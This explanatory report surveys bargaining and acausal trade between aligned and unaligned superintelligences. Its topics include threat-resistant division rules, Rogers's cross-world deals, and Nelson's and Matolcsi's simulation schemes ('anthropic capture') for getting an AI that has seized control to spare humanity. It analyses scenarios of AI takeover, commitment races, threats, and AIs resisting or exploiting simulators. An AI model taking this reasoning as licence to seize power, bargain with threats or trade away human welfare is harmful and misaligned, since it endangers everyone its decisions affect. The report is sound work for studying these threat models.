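An aligned AI may be especially exposed to threats because human values include a strong aversion to suffering. A rival that threatened to create a great deal of suffering could push the aligned AI's disagreement point far below zero. By contrast, the worst anyone can do to an AI that values only paperclips is leave it with no paperclips.

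In September 2022, Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, proposed the ROSE value, a way to divide gains that was meant to make such threats unprofitable. Diffractor's earlier post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* examined solutions in which each side's payoff depends on how far it could get ahead of the other. A player can get further ahead by damaging its opponent, without making itself any better off.

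Diffractor starts by supposing that one player has the initiative. That player compensates the other for whatever the other could have gained by acting in its own interest, and keeps the rest of the surplus. The players' final payoffs are an average over who has the initiative. The thumbtack AI's device is worthless under this scheme, because the thumbtack AI would gain nothing by using it. If the thumbtack AI would gain 0.01 by using the device, it could expect some compensation for not using it, but the amount would depend on that 0.01 and not on the damage to the paperclip AI. Diffractor proved that giving players buttons that only destroy one another's utility leaves the payoffs unchanged, however powerful the buttons are.

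One reader objected with the example of a baker who has already baked a loaf and can either hand it over or throw it away. He gains nothing by throwing it away, so the customer need pay only a cent for it, and the baker can't recover the cost of his flour. The reader suggested that the two agree on a price before he bakes it.

The ROSE value doesn't deal with every threat. A player can threaten to do something harmful unless it is paid, and this is hard to distinguish mathematically from an honest offer to do something useful for a fee. Some games also have several ROSE solutions, so the players would have to bargain over which to use. Diffractor was unsure whether the ROSE value was the right threat-resistant solution. An AI that profits from threats has no reason to adopt the rule unless others refuse to reward its threats, and it might commit to its threats before they commit to refusing.

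Rivals who favour different rules could still reduce the damage from failing to agree. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, discusses changes to the way agents bargain that make all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, two AIs might agree to hold a 60-40 lottery instead of going to war if talks fail, while both keep bargaining as if war would follow. They could agree to this without sharing an idea of fairness, but each would have to trust the other to keep bargaining as before.

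### When the parties expect different things

Harsanyi's fixed weights also require the parties to have the same beliefs. Dai's successor would average its parents' beliefs, but parents who disagree can usually do better by betting.

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) give the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

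A robot with fixed weights can't give them both 27. If Alice's weight is above two thirds, the robot gives her the whole cake, and if her weight is below one third, it gives Bob the whole cake. In between, it cuts the cake in half. The colour can affect the split only when her weight is exactly one third or two thirds, and even then one of them would expect at most 20.

Critch and Russell prove a general result about policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another. An agent that follows such a policy evaluates each party's interests using that party's own beliefs. It also multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that the party had given to what the agent has since observed:

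current weight ∝ starting weight × probability the party gave to the observations.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's 0.1, and the robot gives her the whole cake. If they had held the same beliefs, both weights would have changed by the same factor, and the robot would have followed Harsanyi's formula with fixed weights.

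An aligned AI that joined such a successor couldn't count on a fixed share for human values. Suppose both sides have logarithmic utility, so that weights equal shares, and human values start with 10%. If the unaligned side assigns 60% probability to each outcome that occurs and the aligned side assigns 50%, the share for human values falls to 1.8% after ten observations and 0.3% after twenty. If the aligned side were the better predictor by the same margin, that share would rise to 41% after ten.

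The aligned AI could insist on a guaranteed minimum share. Both sides would then give up some of what they expected to gain, because each expects its own predictions to prove better. A side whose weight fell would also lose less of its share if both sides had more sharply concave utilities. If each side's utility were −1 divided by its share, a hundredfold fall in a side's relative weight would cut its relative share only tenfold.

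Superintelligences might have little to bet on, because two AIs that had pooled their evidence might agree on most things. Their weights would then hardly move. Critch and Russell assume instead that each party knows exactly what the other believes and still doesn't want to change its mind. A party that has lost its bets would also have a reason to abandon the agreement. Critch and Russell expect the benefits only if the parties remain willing to uphold it. They hope that better terms for shared ownership will make countries more willing to build a powerful AI together instead of racing to build their own.

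Abram Demski (2021), in *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, applied the result to agents that agree on a joint policy, perhaps by acausal trade, without building a successor. Their weights shift as money does among gamblers who follow the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of one's money to stake on a bet. The rule suits someone whose utility is logarithmic in money. An agent in a coalition is usually in a different position, because losing a little weight may make no difference to it and losing slightly more may leave it with nothing, as with the thumbtacks in region B.

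A selfish agent would bet cautiously near such a point, but the Pareto-optimal policy does not include this caution. Demski concludes that the agents are betting for the good of the whole coalition. An aligned AI with a small weight might therefore have to accept bets that it would refuse if it were acting only for human values.

A comment on Demski's post suggests another way to understand the bets, in which every possible future happens. An agent's "beliefs" then describe how much it cares about each future. A bet trades influence in one future for influence in another, so an aligned AI that lost weight in one would have gained it in another.

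## How could a small chance of aligned AI matter where AI is unaligned?

A world whose only superintelligence is unaligned has no AI to bargain for human values. Pi Rogers argues in *Even if we lose, we win* that aligned AIs in other worlds, where humans succeeded, would still represent those values.

### The terms of the deal

The argument extends the coin toss in which Alice or Bob wins $10 and the winner pays the loser $5. Suppose instead that Alice has a 90% chance of winning. Rogers suggests that each should pay in proportion to the other's chance, so Alice would pay Bob $1 if she won, and Bob would pay Alice $9 if he won. Either way, Alice would end up with $9 and Bob with $1, which is what each would have won on average without a deal.

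On the same terms, if aligned AIs control a tenth of all worlds by measure and paperclip makers control the rest, every world becomes one-tenth utopia. The share that human values get is therefore roughly proportional to the measure of worlds with aligned AI, written p below. (Whether a person's 10% credence in success tells us anything about p is a separate dispute.)

Rogers thinks superintelligences would settle on these terms because they are a Schelling point, an option that people who can't communicate both choose because it stands out. For example, two friends who lose each other in a railway station might both wait under the big clock. Each AI would also refuse unfair terms as a policy, so that nobody gains by proposing them. In the post's example of unfair terms for the even toss, Alice pays $6 if she wins and Bob pays only $4 if he does. Alice would refuse those terms even without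 the policy, because they leave her with a certain $14 and she values the bare toss at about $14.14. Terms of $5.50 and $4.50 would be a better example, because they leave her with $14.50, so she would gain by accepting them but might still refuse on principle.

### Agreeing without contact

An older forum puzzle, *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem*, shows how two AIs might reach such an agreement even after a coin toss has decided which of them runs. A computer scientist has two AIs ready to run, one aligned and one that makes paperclips, identical in everything except their goals. She tosses a coin, it lands heads, and she starts the aligned one. Some years later it learns about the toss. The puzzle is whether it should make some paperclips for the sake of the AI she would have started on tails.

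A commenter called cousin_it argued that an aligned AI and a paperclip AI could both keep a deal, as long as each can know the other's source code. In this proposal, each AI keeps its side if it can prove, in fewer than a million steps, that either both AIs will keep the deal or neither will. That statement is true because both AIs act on the same condition, and it has a short proof. Both AIs therefore find the proof and keep the deal.

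Now suppose the paperclip AI has a rule of never giving up resources. A proof of the statement would make the aligned AI the only one to give up resources, and the statement would then be false. If the AIs' methods of proof are sound, no such proof exists, and the aligned AI keeps everything.

Rogers relies on this kind of cooperation "or similar". The scheme shows that programs can make an exchange without any contact, and that neither can cheat. But both programs must contain the right rule, and the AI that the scientist never started must be simple or familiar enough for the other to reconstruct. The puzzle makes this reconstruction easy by putting both AIs on one computer. Other versions of the argument, such as *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, use simulations as the means of trade.

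### What each side gains when the chance is 1%

Rogers gives no worked figures for long odds, so the calculations from here on are this report's illustrations. They use square-root utility because logarithmic utility would make getting nothing infinitely bad, so any deal would look worthwhile.

Let p be 0.01, and let both sides have square-root utility. Without a deal, human values get everything in 1% of worlds and nothing in the other 99%, so their expected utility is 0.01 × √1 = 0.01. The unaligned AI's is 0.99. If every world instead gives human values 1%, the figures are

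√0.01 = 0.1 for human values, and √0.99 ≈ 0.995 for the AI.

The AI gives up 1% of each world it controls and receives 99% of the few worlds it had lost. Human values do ten times as well, while the AI gains only about half a percent because it already had nearly everything.

Both sides would gain from many other divisions too. If human values get a share h in every world, they gain when √h is more than 0.01, so when h is above 0.01%. The AI gains when √(1 − h) is more than 0.99, so when h is below 1.99%. The top of this range is 199 times the bottom, so even if we know that a deal is possible, we know little about how much humanity would get.

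Under the bargaining rules from economics, human values get less here than the proportional share Rogers expects. Nash's rule gives them about 0.72% of each world, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives about 0.80%. As p gets smaller, the share under Nash's rule approaches two thirds of p, or one third of p if the AI has linear utility. The share is therefore still roughly proportional to p under these rules.

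### When only one side has concave utility

If both sides have linear utility, no deal can benefit both. Giving human values a share h of every world yields an expected utility of h for human values and 1 − h for the AI, compared with 0.01 and 0.99 without a deal. Any h other than 1% therefore leaves one side worse off. Giving different shares in different worlds doesn't help, since the two expected utilities always add up to 1.

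But a trade can benefit both sides even if only one is risk-averse, as with fire insurance. In the mad scientist's case, cousin_it assumed that humans would prefer a guaranteed 40% of the universe to a 50% chance of all of it, while the paperclip AI would care only about the expected number of paperclips. Both sides would then do better if human values got 40% and paperclips 60% however the coin landed than if the winner of the toss took everything.

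The same thing works at 1%. Suppose aligned AIs hand over 10% of their worlds to an unaligned AI with linear utility. It receives 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of everything. To break even, it can give human values 0.001 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.1% of each of its own worlds. Human values then have an expected utility of

0.01 × √0.9 + 0.99 × √0.00101 ≈ 0.041,

about four times what they had without a deal. An AI that merely breaks even has no reason to take part, so the aligned AIs would have to offer better terms. They can afford to. If they gave ten times the fair price, human values would still get almost twice as much as with no deal.

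If the aligned AIs offer enough, they can trade even with an AI that has convex utility. Rogers rules this out because holding everything in some worlds and nothing in others is already the riskiest way to hold a given expected amount, but a generous offer raises the expected amount. Suppose the AI's utility is the square of its share, and the aligned AIs hand over 90% of each of their worlds. The AI would then break even if it gave up 0.41% of each of its own.

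| Unaligned AI's utility | Aligned AIs hand over | Unaligned AI hands over | Expected utility of human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any (no deal) | 0% | 0% | 0.010 |
| Linear, ten times the fair price | 10% | 0.01% | 0.019 |
| Linear, fair price | 10% | 0.10% | 0.041 |
| Linear, fair price | 99% | 1% | 0.100 |
| Square of its share, break-even | 90% | 0.41% | 0.067 |

All these figures depend on human values being concave. If human values were linear and only the AI's utility were concave, humanity could get just under 1.99% of each world at most, less than twice the 1% it could expect without a deal.

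One reader of *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem* thought that preferring a guaranteed share to a gamble was a mistake, and that people would serve their own values better by modifying themselves to remove their risk aversion. cousin_it replied with the example of someone who needs a loaf of bread and would enjoy a trip to the circus, each costing a dollar. A guaranteed dollar is better for her than a 60% chance of two dollars, because without bread she starves. She would refuse an offer to make her indifferent to risk, because she would then take the gamble and might starve. People generally meet their most important needs first, so extra resources are worth less to them.

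The reply's claim that concave utility is rational is correct, but it is less convincing as evidence about galaxies, because the needs that come first may take few resources to meet on that scale. If someone thinks each additional happy life adds as much value as the last, more space is worth about the same to her however much she already has, so she should want something close to the linear deal.

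### Is alignment work still worth doing?

If even a paperclip maker will provide some utopia, aligning AI may seem less urgent. A commenter on *Even if we lose, we win* raised a related worry that the deal only moves utopia from worlds with aligned AI to worlds with unaligned AI, leaving the total unchanged. Rogers agreed, adding that the total might even fall, but compared the deal to insurance, which lowers the buyer's expected wealth but raises her expected utility. Under Nash's rule, human values' overall share of resources falls from 1% to 0.72%, while their expected utility becomes about eight and a half times as large.

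The fixed total is also the reason that alignment work keeps its value. On Rogers's terms, human values get a fraction p of all resources whether or not there is a deal, so raising p from 1% to 2% doubles their resources either way. What changes is how much the extra resources are worth. If the share in every world equals p, the expected utility of human values is √p instead of p, and a small increase in p is worth 1/(2√p) times as much as it would be without a deal:

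- at p = 0.01, five times as much;
- at p = 0.25, the same;
- at p = 0.81, a little over half as much.

The fivefold figure is for a very small increase. The whole step from 1% to 2% is worth about four times as much with the deal as without it. So the deal makes alignment work more valuable to people who think success is unlikely, and less valuable to those who put the chance of success above one in four.

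The worry does hold for a single world taken alone. Once p is settled and everyone keeps the deal, human values get 1% of a world whether its AI is aligned or not. But this is no reason to relax, because people in the other worlds would reason the same way, and p would fall in all of them.

Rogers also concludes that if we can't give an AI human values, we should at least try to give it a concave utility function, so that it will trade. Rogers even finds it plausible that this matters more than alignment, because the number of worlds with concave AIs determines how many give human values anything. Suppose that AIs willing to trade, including the aligned ones, control a fraction c of all worlds. If they have square-root utility and trade on proportional terms, the expected utility of human values is √(p × c), which is 0.071 when p is 1% and c is 50%. Doubling either number would raise it equally,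 but an extra percentage point of aligned AI would raise it about forty times as much as an extra percentage point of AIs willing to trade. Making AIs concave is therefore the better aim only if it is far easier than aligning them. The earlier figures also suggest that concavity matters less than Rogers thinks, since linear AIs and some convex ones would trade on the right terms.

With much less confidence, Rogers wonders whether speeding up AI development might be good. If aligned AIs had enough to offer, a paperclip maker might spare the people alive at the time, or scan their brains before killing them and revive them later in its small utopia. Even then, Rogers thinks alignment would probably be the better thing to work on. The square-root model does not support speeding up. If speeding up halved p from 1% to 0.5%, the expected utility of human values would fall by 0.029 with the deal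 and by 0.005 without it.

### Choosing a plan by quantum dice

An unaligned AI looking back at history might find that humans never had anything close to a 10% chance of building aligned AI. Rogers imagines that researchers were drawn to the same bad plan in almost every branch, so aligned AI exists in hardly any of them and has almost nothing to offer. Rogers therefore suggests that a large group of alignment researchers might agree to follow one plan, chosen with a quantum random number generator.

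Suppose there are ten equally promising plans, exactly one of which would work. If researchers in every branch choose the same plan, there is a 10% chance that nearly every branch gets an aligned AI and a 90% chance that none does. Under square-root utility, that is worth 0.1. If they instead choose by rolling a ten-sided quantum die, then on the many-worlds reading each plan gets a tenth of the branches, and one branch in ten is sure to get an aligned AI. This is still worth 0.1 without a deal, but √0.1, or about 0.32, with one, because the aligned AIs have worlds to trade with whichever plan works.

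The advantage depends on the plans being about equally good. Suppose one plan has a 10% chance of being the one that works and each of the other nine has 1%. Using the first plan everywhere is again worth 0.1. Choosing by a fair ten-sided die would reduce that to 0.06, and even the best weighting, which gives the first plan about 92% of the branches, would raise it only to 0.104. Few researchers think the tenth-best plan is as promising as the best one, so rolling the die would usually be worse than using the best plan everywhere.

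A commenter similarly argued that the proposal assumes the alternative plans would together succeed in many more cases than the plan experts prefer. The commenter thought rolling dice would make no real difference if the true chance of success were 10⁻²⁵.

### Why Rogers is only half convinced

Rogers's credence was around 50% because of one of the comments and uncertainty about Rogers's own values. The uncertainty about values matters because linear human values would remove most of the gain. A reader asked whether the 50% was conditional on the post's premises being true. If it was, the overall chance that an unaligned AI would give human values a share of the universe is lower.

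The most serious criticism in the comments is that nobody knows how bargaining between worlds would go. One commenter thought it might be ruthless, with superintelligences that have sophisticated decision theories exploiting civilisations that have simpler ones, for example by winning commitment races. *The Commitment Races problem* describes these races, in which agents try to bind themselves as early as possible, as a driver playing chicken might throw away the steering wheel so that the other driver has to swerve.

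If an unaligned AI committed itself to giving human values no more than 0.02% of each world, an aligned AI would still do better by accepting, because the deal would be worth √0.0002, or about 0.014, and refusing would be worth 0.01. The outcome for human values would then be 41% better than with no deal, instead of ten times as good, and the unaligned AI would keep nearly all the benefit. The aligned AI could protect itself by refusing unfair terms as a policy, as Rogers expects, but that policy is also a commitment, and it works only if the unaligned AI takes it into account before making its own commitment.

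### Rival developers

The same reasoning may apply to people who are still deciding how fast to build AI. In *How LDT helps reduce the AI arms race* (December 2023), Tamsin Leake considers the heads of two companies, each racing to build a superintelligence that would serve its owner's values. (LDT is logical decision theory, a family that includes the updateless kind.) Both would like to slow down and make sure their AI is aligned, but each fears that the other would use the delay to win. So both race, and there are more worlds in which the winning AI is unaligned and everyone dies.

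Leake advises each leader to slow down and, if they win, to tell their AI to maximise a mixture of both leaders' utility functions. The weights would depend on how often each leader launches an aligned AI across the possible timelines and how likely it is that both would have followed this procedure. A leader who would have kept everything therefore gets little or nothing from a rival's victory. Bluffing wouldn't help, because the winner's superintelligence would judge what the loser would have done.

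If this worked, it wouldn't need a treaty or inspectors. That would matter to people who think a treaty is out of reach, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who called the hope for one "fanciful" in a 2024 passage quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*. The deal also requires less than Rogers's does, because the two leaders live in the same world, can talk to each other, and choose their speed before either knows who will win.

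A reply to Leake tested the idea with made-up numbers. If both leaders race, everyone dies. If only one races, that leader wins 80% of the time. If neither races, each wins half the time. In the last two cases, the winner's AI is aligned. With linear utility, following the procedure gives each leader an expected half of the universe. But a leader who races alone and keeps everything can expect 80% of it, even though the rival will share nothing after a win. The racer loses only the half-share the rival would have given in the 20% of cases where the rival wins, which is too small a punishment to deter racing.

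The procedure becomes stable if racing alone is dangerous enough. With the same numbers, a lone racer with linear utility does worse than a cooperator if racing has more than a 37.5% chance of killing everyone. With square-root utility the threshold falls to about 12%, because a guaranteed half is then worth more. So the advice works best for leaders who would be satisfied with half and who believe that their own rushing could be fatal. Leake accepts that a leader who is sure of building an aligned AI at any speed has no reason to slow down, but urges such leaders to ask whether their confidence is justified when many alignment researchers disagree.

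The reply also pointed out that Leake's cooperative outcome isn't the only stable one. One leader might race and expect the other to settle for a 20% chance, which is better than certain death. If both try this, everyone dies. Neither leader can make a binding promise to share, either. A leader who sincerely intends to share may feel differently after winning, or may lose control of the company to someone who never agreed to share. Some people would take the gamble anyway, because they would hate to see an enemy get half.

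## Could simulations persuade an unaligned AI to spare humanity?

In the deals described so far, an unaligned AI has to give something up even though it can see that it has already won. Simulations could take that certainty away. An AI that has just seized control might be unable to tell whether its world is real or a simulation. It might then spare the humans there because whoever is running the simulation could reward it for doing so. Similarly, a hotel receptionist who can't tell undercover inspectors from ordinary guests has a reason to be polite to everyone.

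### From a deterrent to an exchange

Rolf Nelson suggested in 2007 that humans could deter a rogue AI by making a promise before anyone builds one. They would promise that if they later build a friendly AI, they will have it simulate many rogue AIs, each believing it has taken over the real world. In the usual illustration, the rogue AI wants to finish a long calculation, and turning Earth into computer hardware would help. The simulators finish the calculation for any simulated AI that leaves Earth alone and shut down any that doesn't. An AI in the real world can't rule out that it is simulated, so it may leave Earth alone too.

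The illustration uses a calculation because the answer is equally good wherever a computer works it out. A paperclip maker might not value simulated paperclips, in which case these simulators would have nothing to offer it.

An early objection was that the rogue AI would commit to ignoring the promise before the friendly AI committed to running the simulations. Before looking at the outside world, the rogue AI could rewrite itself so that it couldn't understand talk of simulations. The friendly AI would find that its simulations had no effect on such a mind and might not run them.

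But deafness doesn't help if the simulators keep simulating deaf AIs anyway. Suppose the AI has a 99% chance of finishing its calculation if it uses up Earth, and a 95% chance if it spares Earth, because the humans might then switch it off. A deaf AI uses up Earth, so it succeeds only if its world is real. An AI that listens has a 95% chance whether its world is real or simulated. Deafness is therefore the better choice only if the AI is more than about 96% sure that its world is real. Nelson's proposal doesn't settle whether humans would go on simulating AIs they knew were deaf.

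Later participants in the debate turned the deterrent into an exchange. Rogue AIs spare humans in the worlds they control, and friendly AIs finish the rogue AIs' calculations in the worlds that friendly AIs control. Neither side has to act first. The rogue AI doesn't have to doubt that its world is real, as long as it cares about calculations in other worlds. This is acausal trade again, which raises the question of what purpose the simulations serve.

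Nelson called the deterrent a possible last line of defence. In *Things that could go wrong* (2007), he listed several ways it could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, or its programmers might have built in the assumption that its world was real. He judged the chance of success small but worth pursuing, given the stakes. He also drafted an "Open Promise" for people who didn't yet know what they ought to promise. They would ask a future AI to find the most useful promise they could have made that would take no more than about one part in 100,000 of their resources, and they would then keep it.

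His updated list, *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), adds that an AI might regard the scheme as coercion and ignore it or retaliate as a matter of policy. It also notes that humans never change their behaviour because of simulation arguments, and that other intelligent minds may be the same. The philosopher Adam Elga had considered a case involving a human in 2004, in which Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Dr. Evil can't tell which one he is. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, but wasn't entirely comfortable with the conclusion. Nelson suspected that Elga wouldn't have surrendered in Dr. Evil's place.

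The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the idea "anthropic capture" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines this as a method of control in which an advanced AI thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward.

### Ten planets for one

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* proposes rewarding the paperclip maker with real planets, since it doesn't care about simulated paperclips. In Matolcsi's proposal, humans who have built an aligned superintelligence and settled a large part of the universe use a small fraction of their resources to simulate societies that are about to build AI. The simulations only have to fool a young AI that is just clever enough to take over its world and hasn't yet built more powerful successors. If computer simulations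 weren't convincing enough, the humans could use real planets, where life would evolve and build AI under fake stars.

When an unaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does. To earn the reward, it has to stop anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave people unharmed. It then has to rewrite its code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, stepping in only to stop them from wiping themselves out. After that, it may conquer the rest of the universe.

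The AI has to bind itself to sparing humanity before it is intelligent or well informed enough that it might find out whether its world is real. If it waited until it was sure the world was real, it would have nothing to gain by sparing anyone. After it has bound itself, it can learn whatever it likes. It will probably become more confident that its world is real as it spreads through space, since simulators would have little reason to simulate so much, but the protection for Earth will already be part of its code.

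If the AI does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets, which it may use freely as long as it doesn't torture anyone. If it harms people, or starts testing whether its world is real before it has bound itself, the simulators stop it, and the best it can then expect is a server to run on.

Matolcsi wrote the post partly for such an AI to read. He hoped it would take the post as evidence that successful civilisations make plans of this kind. One commenter expected an AI to ignore any such message in its training data, because the data already contains so much nonsense.

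### When would an AI accept?

Suppose the AI cares only about how many planets it can turn into paperclips, and that its world is either real or one of these simulations. Let q be the probability that it is a simulation. Sparing humans costs the AI one planet if the world is real and earns it ten if it isn't. If the server is worth nothing to it, it should accept when

10q > 1 − q, which means q > 1/11, or about 9%.

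Matolcsi argues that the AI would think a simulation more likely than not, but at his prices it needn't go nearly that far.

The value of q depends on how many simulations the winners run. As before, p is the share of worlds, by measure, that get an aligned AI. If each of those worlds runs s simulations and each of the others contains one real unaligned AI, the odds that an AI is in a simulation are p × s to 1 − p. The table shows three ways for the winners to reach the break-even point when p is 1%.

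| Planets paid to each simulated AI | Lowest q at which the AI accepts | Simulations in each winning world | Total planets paid by each winning world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 9.9 | 99 |
| 99 | 1% | 1 | 99 |

The total is always 99 planets, because there are 99 losing worlds for every winning one and the unaligned AI in each losing world gives up one planet. The winners would give the same fair amount in return if they traded directly with the unaligned AIs, without running simulations.

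Matolcsi agrees that his proposal is basically what people mean by acausal trade between worlds where humans succeed and worlds where they fail. He describes it in terms of simulations because he finds them easier to think about. He also admits that the AI isn't really tricked. People in luckier worlds give up planets to save people in unluckier ones, and they could have filled those planets with happy lives instead. He thinks this makes it a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible overall. He still favours it because he doesn't want an AI to kill his friends and their children.

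### The cost of delay, and other ways to fail

The fastest way for an AI to start settling the universe may be to turn the whole Earth into factories for space probes, which would leave it uninhabitable. If so, an AI that spared humans would lose more than a planet, because parts of the universe would move out of reach while it built factories elsewhere. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach as the universe expands. If a galaxy has a hundred billion planets, an offer of ten planets is far too low to make up for the delay.

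Those three galaxies are about one part in five billion of everything within reach. The AI might also lose territory to expanding alien civilisations, but Matolcsi thinks the nearest are probably at least 100 million light years away. He therefore puts the total loss at no more than one part in a hundred million per year of delay. He thinks people who don't want their families to die would easily raise up to one part in ten million of humanity's resources to make up for such losses.

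Whether that is enough depends on p. If p is 1%, each winning world has to compensate 99 losing ones. At Matolcsi's upper figure, it would have to give up about one part in a million to make up for a year's delay, which is ten times his budget. The budget covers a year's delay only if p is above about 9%, or about 0.2% if the only loss is from the expansion of the universe. One part in a million is still a small sacrifice for most people's lives, so delay ruins the deal only if p is much lower than 1%, as Soares thinks it may well be.

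The AI might lose less than a year, or no time at all. Matolcsi points out that it may want to spend a long time before launch making sure its probes will stay loyal, and that it could build its factories on Mars. But a commenter thought the danger to the AI mattered more than the lost time, since a slower start gives someone longer to build a rival AI.

The promise would protect people less during the takeover. Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to the number of people the AI killed, but an AI racing against rivals could lose the whole universe, which matters far more to it than ten planets. He expects that it wouldn't bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but that the promise wouldn't stop it from bombing the United States if that brought it closer to power.

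The AI also has to guess who the simulators are and what they want. One commenter asked why it shouldn't try to please the descendants of crows, who might have built a civilisation in some other history. Matolcsi replied that crows never feared losing to primates and so never wished for such a deal, whereas many people today do fear losing to AI. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* suggests that any group that fears total defeat, whatever its species, has a reason to run such tests. That would make the simulators more likely to reward some kind of mercy, though they might not care about humans in particular.

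Some AIs might work out that nobody would have simulated them. Matolcsi wants everyone in the simulations, including the AI, to end up glad to have existed. A hopelessly miserable AI could therefore conclude that its world was real and that it was free to kill everyone. Other AIs might want something that the simulators couldn't ethically provide. If an AI wanted above all to hunt foxes, Matolcsi would offer it thirty planets with robot foxes instead of ten with real ones, but he accepts that no compromise may be possible with some AIs.

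The AI might also not take the argument seriously. Matolcsi suspects that such an AI would struggle to take over the world, but he admits that some very shrewd politicians would never give up anything real for the sake of hypothetical simulators. Even Matolcsi, who thinks humans are probably in a simulation too, tentatively concludes that this shouldn't affect what they do. He thinks the AI's situation is different because it would have a good idea of what its simulators wanted, while humans don't have a good idea of what theirs want.

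### What do the simulations add?

An unaligned AI could run simulations too. In a comment on Matolcsi's post, Lucius Bushnaq imagined one that had taken over the universe and simulated young AIs in worlds where they could pursue their goals undisturbed. Unaligned AIs would have the resources to do this if they controlled most worlds. With p at 1% and a thousand simulations in each winning world, about a hundred in each losing world would lower the chance that a young AI is in a human simulation to below 1 in 11.

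But this wouldn't change what an AI that counts paperclips decides. The threshold of 1 in 11 assumed that every world was either real or a human simulation. If the AI's choice makes no difference in Bushnaq's simulations, it can ignore them and weigh the chance of gaining ten planets against the chance of losing one. In this example, there are still about ten human simulations for every real takeover, so sparing humans is an excellent bet.

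To change that, the victorious AI would have to reward simulated AIs for refusing to spare humans. Matolcsi replies that the rewards would take most of the resources. He thinks an AI with linear utility would find it hard to offer more than people who are willing to give up many planets to save one. He is less sure about an AI that cares only about its own survival. It might conquer the universe, simulate its early self many times and let every copy live, and he doesn't know how to reason about that strategy.

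Bushnaq also argued that simulations can't raise humanity's share above what ordinary bargaining would give it, which is roughly proportional to humanity's chance of winning. If that share is only big enough to keep people alive for a year, simulations won't keep them alive any longer.

The constant total in the table supports him. A million simulations in each winning world would make a young AI 99.99% sure that it was in a simulation. But if the winners offered only a millionth of a planet in each simulation, the AI would still refuse, because they would be offering one planet in total when a fair trade would require 99. Matolcsi accepts the limit and says he only wants to trade away part of that small share. Another commenter, ryan_greenblatt, thought that a hundred-millionth of the AI's expected resources should be enough to keep humans alive.

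Soares went further and said that neither the simulations nor their number made any difference. An AI that cares about the outside world would choose the policy that produces the most paperclips in reality as a whole. All its copies would follow the same policy, so it gains nothing by counting them. In his example, humanity survives in one branch in a billion and simulates the AI a trillion times there, so the AI should think it is a thousand times more likely to be in a simulation than in the real world. Soares answered that it would still do better to take the universe in front of it, because everything in a billionth of reality is worth less than that universe. He had misread the proposal as requiring the AI to give up the whole universe, and he withdrew that part of the objection when ryan_greenblatt pointed out that it required only one planet, but his point about counting copies doesn't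 depend on the mistake.

### An offer or a threat?

An AI might instead care about its own experiences and give weight to every copy that has them, so the number of simulations would matter to it. But Soares argued that the humans would then be making a threat. The AI would be better off if they never simulated it, and they would simulate it only because they expected it to give in. A sensible AI would have a policy of refusing such threats.

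Matolcsi denies that this is a threat. He thinks most AIs would be glad that someone had simulated them, because those that cooperate receive planets and even those that refuse can retire safely to a server. He wants every AI to benefit from being created, partly for moral reasons and partly so that nobody can classify his bargaining as a threat.

Who is right depends on how the AI adds up its experiences. If it wants as much good experience as possible in total, Matolcsi is making it an offer, because every simulation adds some. But if it cares how well its copies do on average, the simulations harm it even if it cooperates, so it would have good reason to resist. Every copy that took over would own a universe if there were no simulations, but with 99 simulations for each real takeover, 99 copies out of 100 would get ten planets at most.

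Matolcsi's terms for an AI that wants only to survive are closer to a threat. He thinks humans could demand much more from it, because it has little use for the rest of the universe. If it handed power to an aligned successor, the simulators would guarantee its survival. If it merely spared the people on Earth, it would have a 50% chance of surviving, and if it harmed people unnecessarily, at most 25%. Without the simulations, an AI that had really taken over might have expected to survive almost for certain. Matolcsi grants that people might call this part of the plan a deception, though he wouldn't. The commenter habryka warned that anyone who tried to fool young superintelligences would probably face retaliation from mature ones.

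habryka also thought that simulating an AI millions of times was mostly a distraction and that the post should have stuck to trade between worlds. Matolcsi agreed that the number of simulations wouldn't matter to an ideal acausal trader. But he thought his critics were too confident that the first AI to take over would be one, and saw a decent chance that it would be something like a causal reasoner.

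Such an AI would keep everything if it knew that its world was real, but if it thinks it may be in a simulation, it has an ordinary reason to cooperate, because sparing humans may cause it to receive ten planets. Matolcsi also pointed out that dividing ten million planets among a million simulated AIs would require little more from the winners than giving them all to one.

He added that the winners might need simulations anyway, to find out which AIs would have spared humans. *acausal normalcy* argues that agents can predict each other more efficiently with arguments or formal proofs than with simulations. If each simulated the other, each simulation would have to contain another, without end. The two programs in the mad scientist's puzzle avoided this by looking for a proof, but a young AI that had just seized power might not be built to look for one.

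An AI that responds to simulations may also be easy for others to exploit. ryan_greenblatt warned that such AIs might lose everything they own to other parties making similar offers. Matolcsi thinks it quite plausible that the AI would think of humanity's descendants before any other simulators, and so would commit to protecting Earth before it made any worse deals.

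## Does uncertainty about alignment give humanity anything to trade?

A bargain between worlds requires aligned AIs in some worlds that have something to trade. If they control 1% of worlds, they have plenty to trade, but nobody knows how much they control. People have only their uncertainty about whether humans will align the first superintelligence, and Nate Soares doubts that an unaligned AI would give anything in exchange for that.

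### Cooperating for gain

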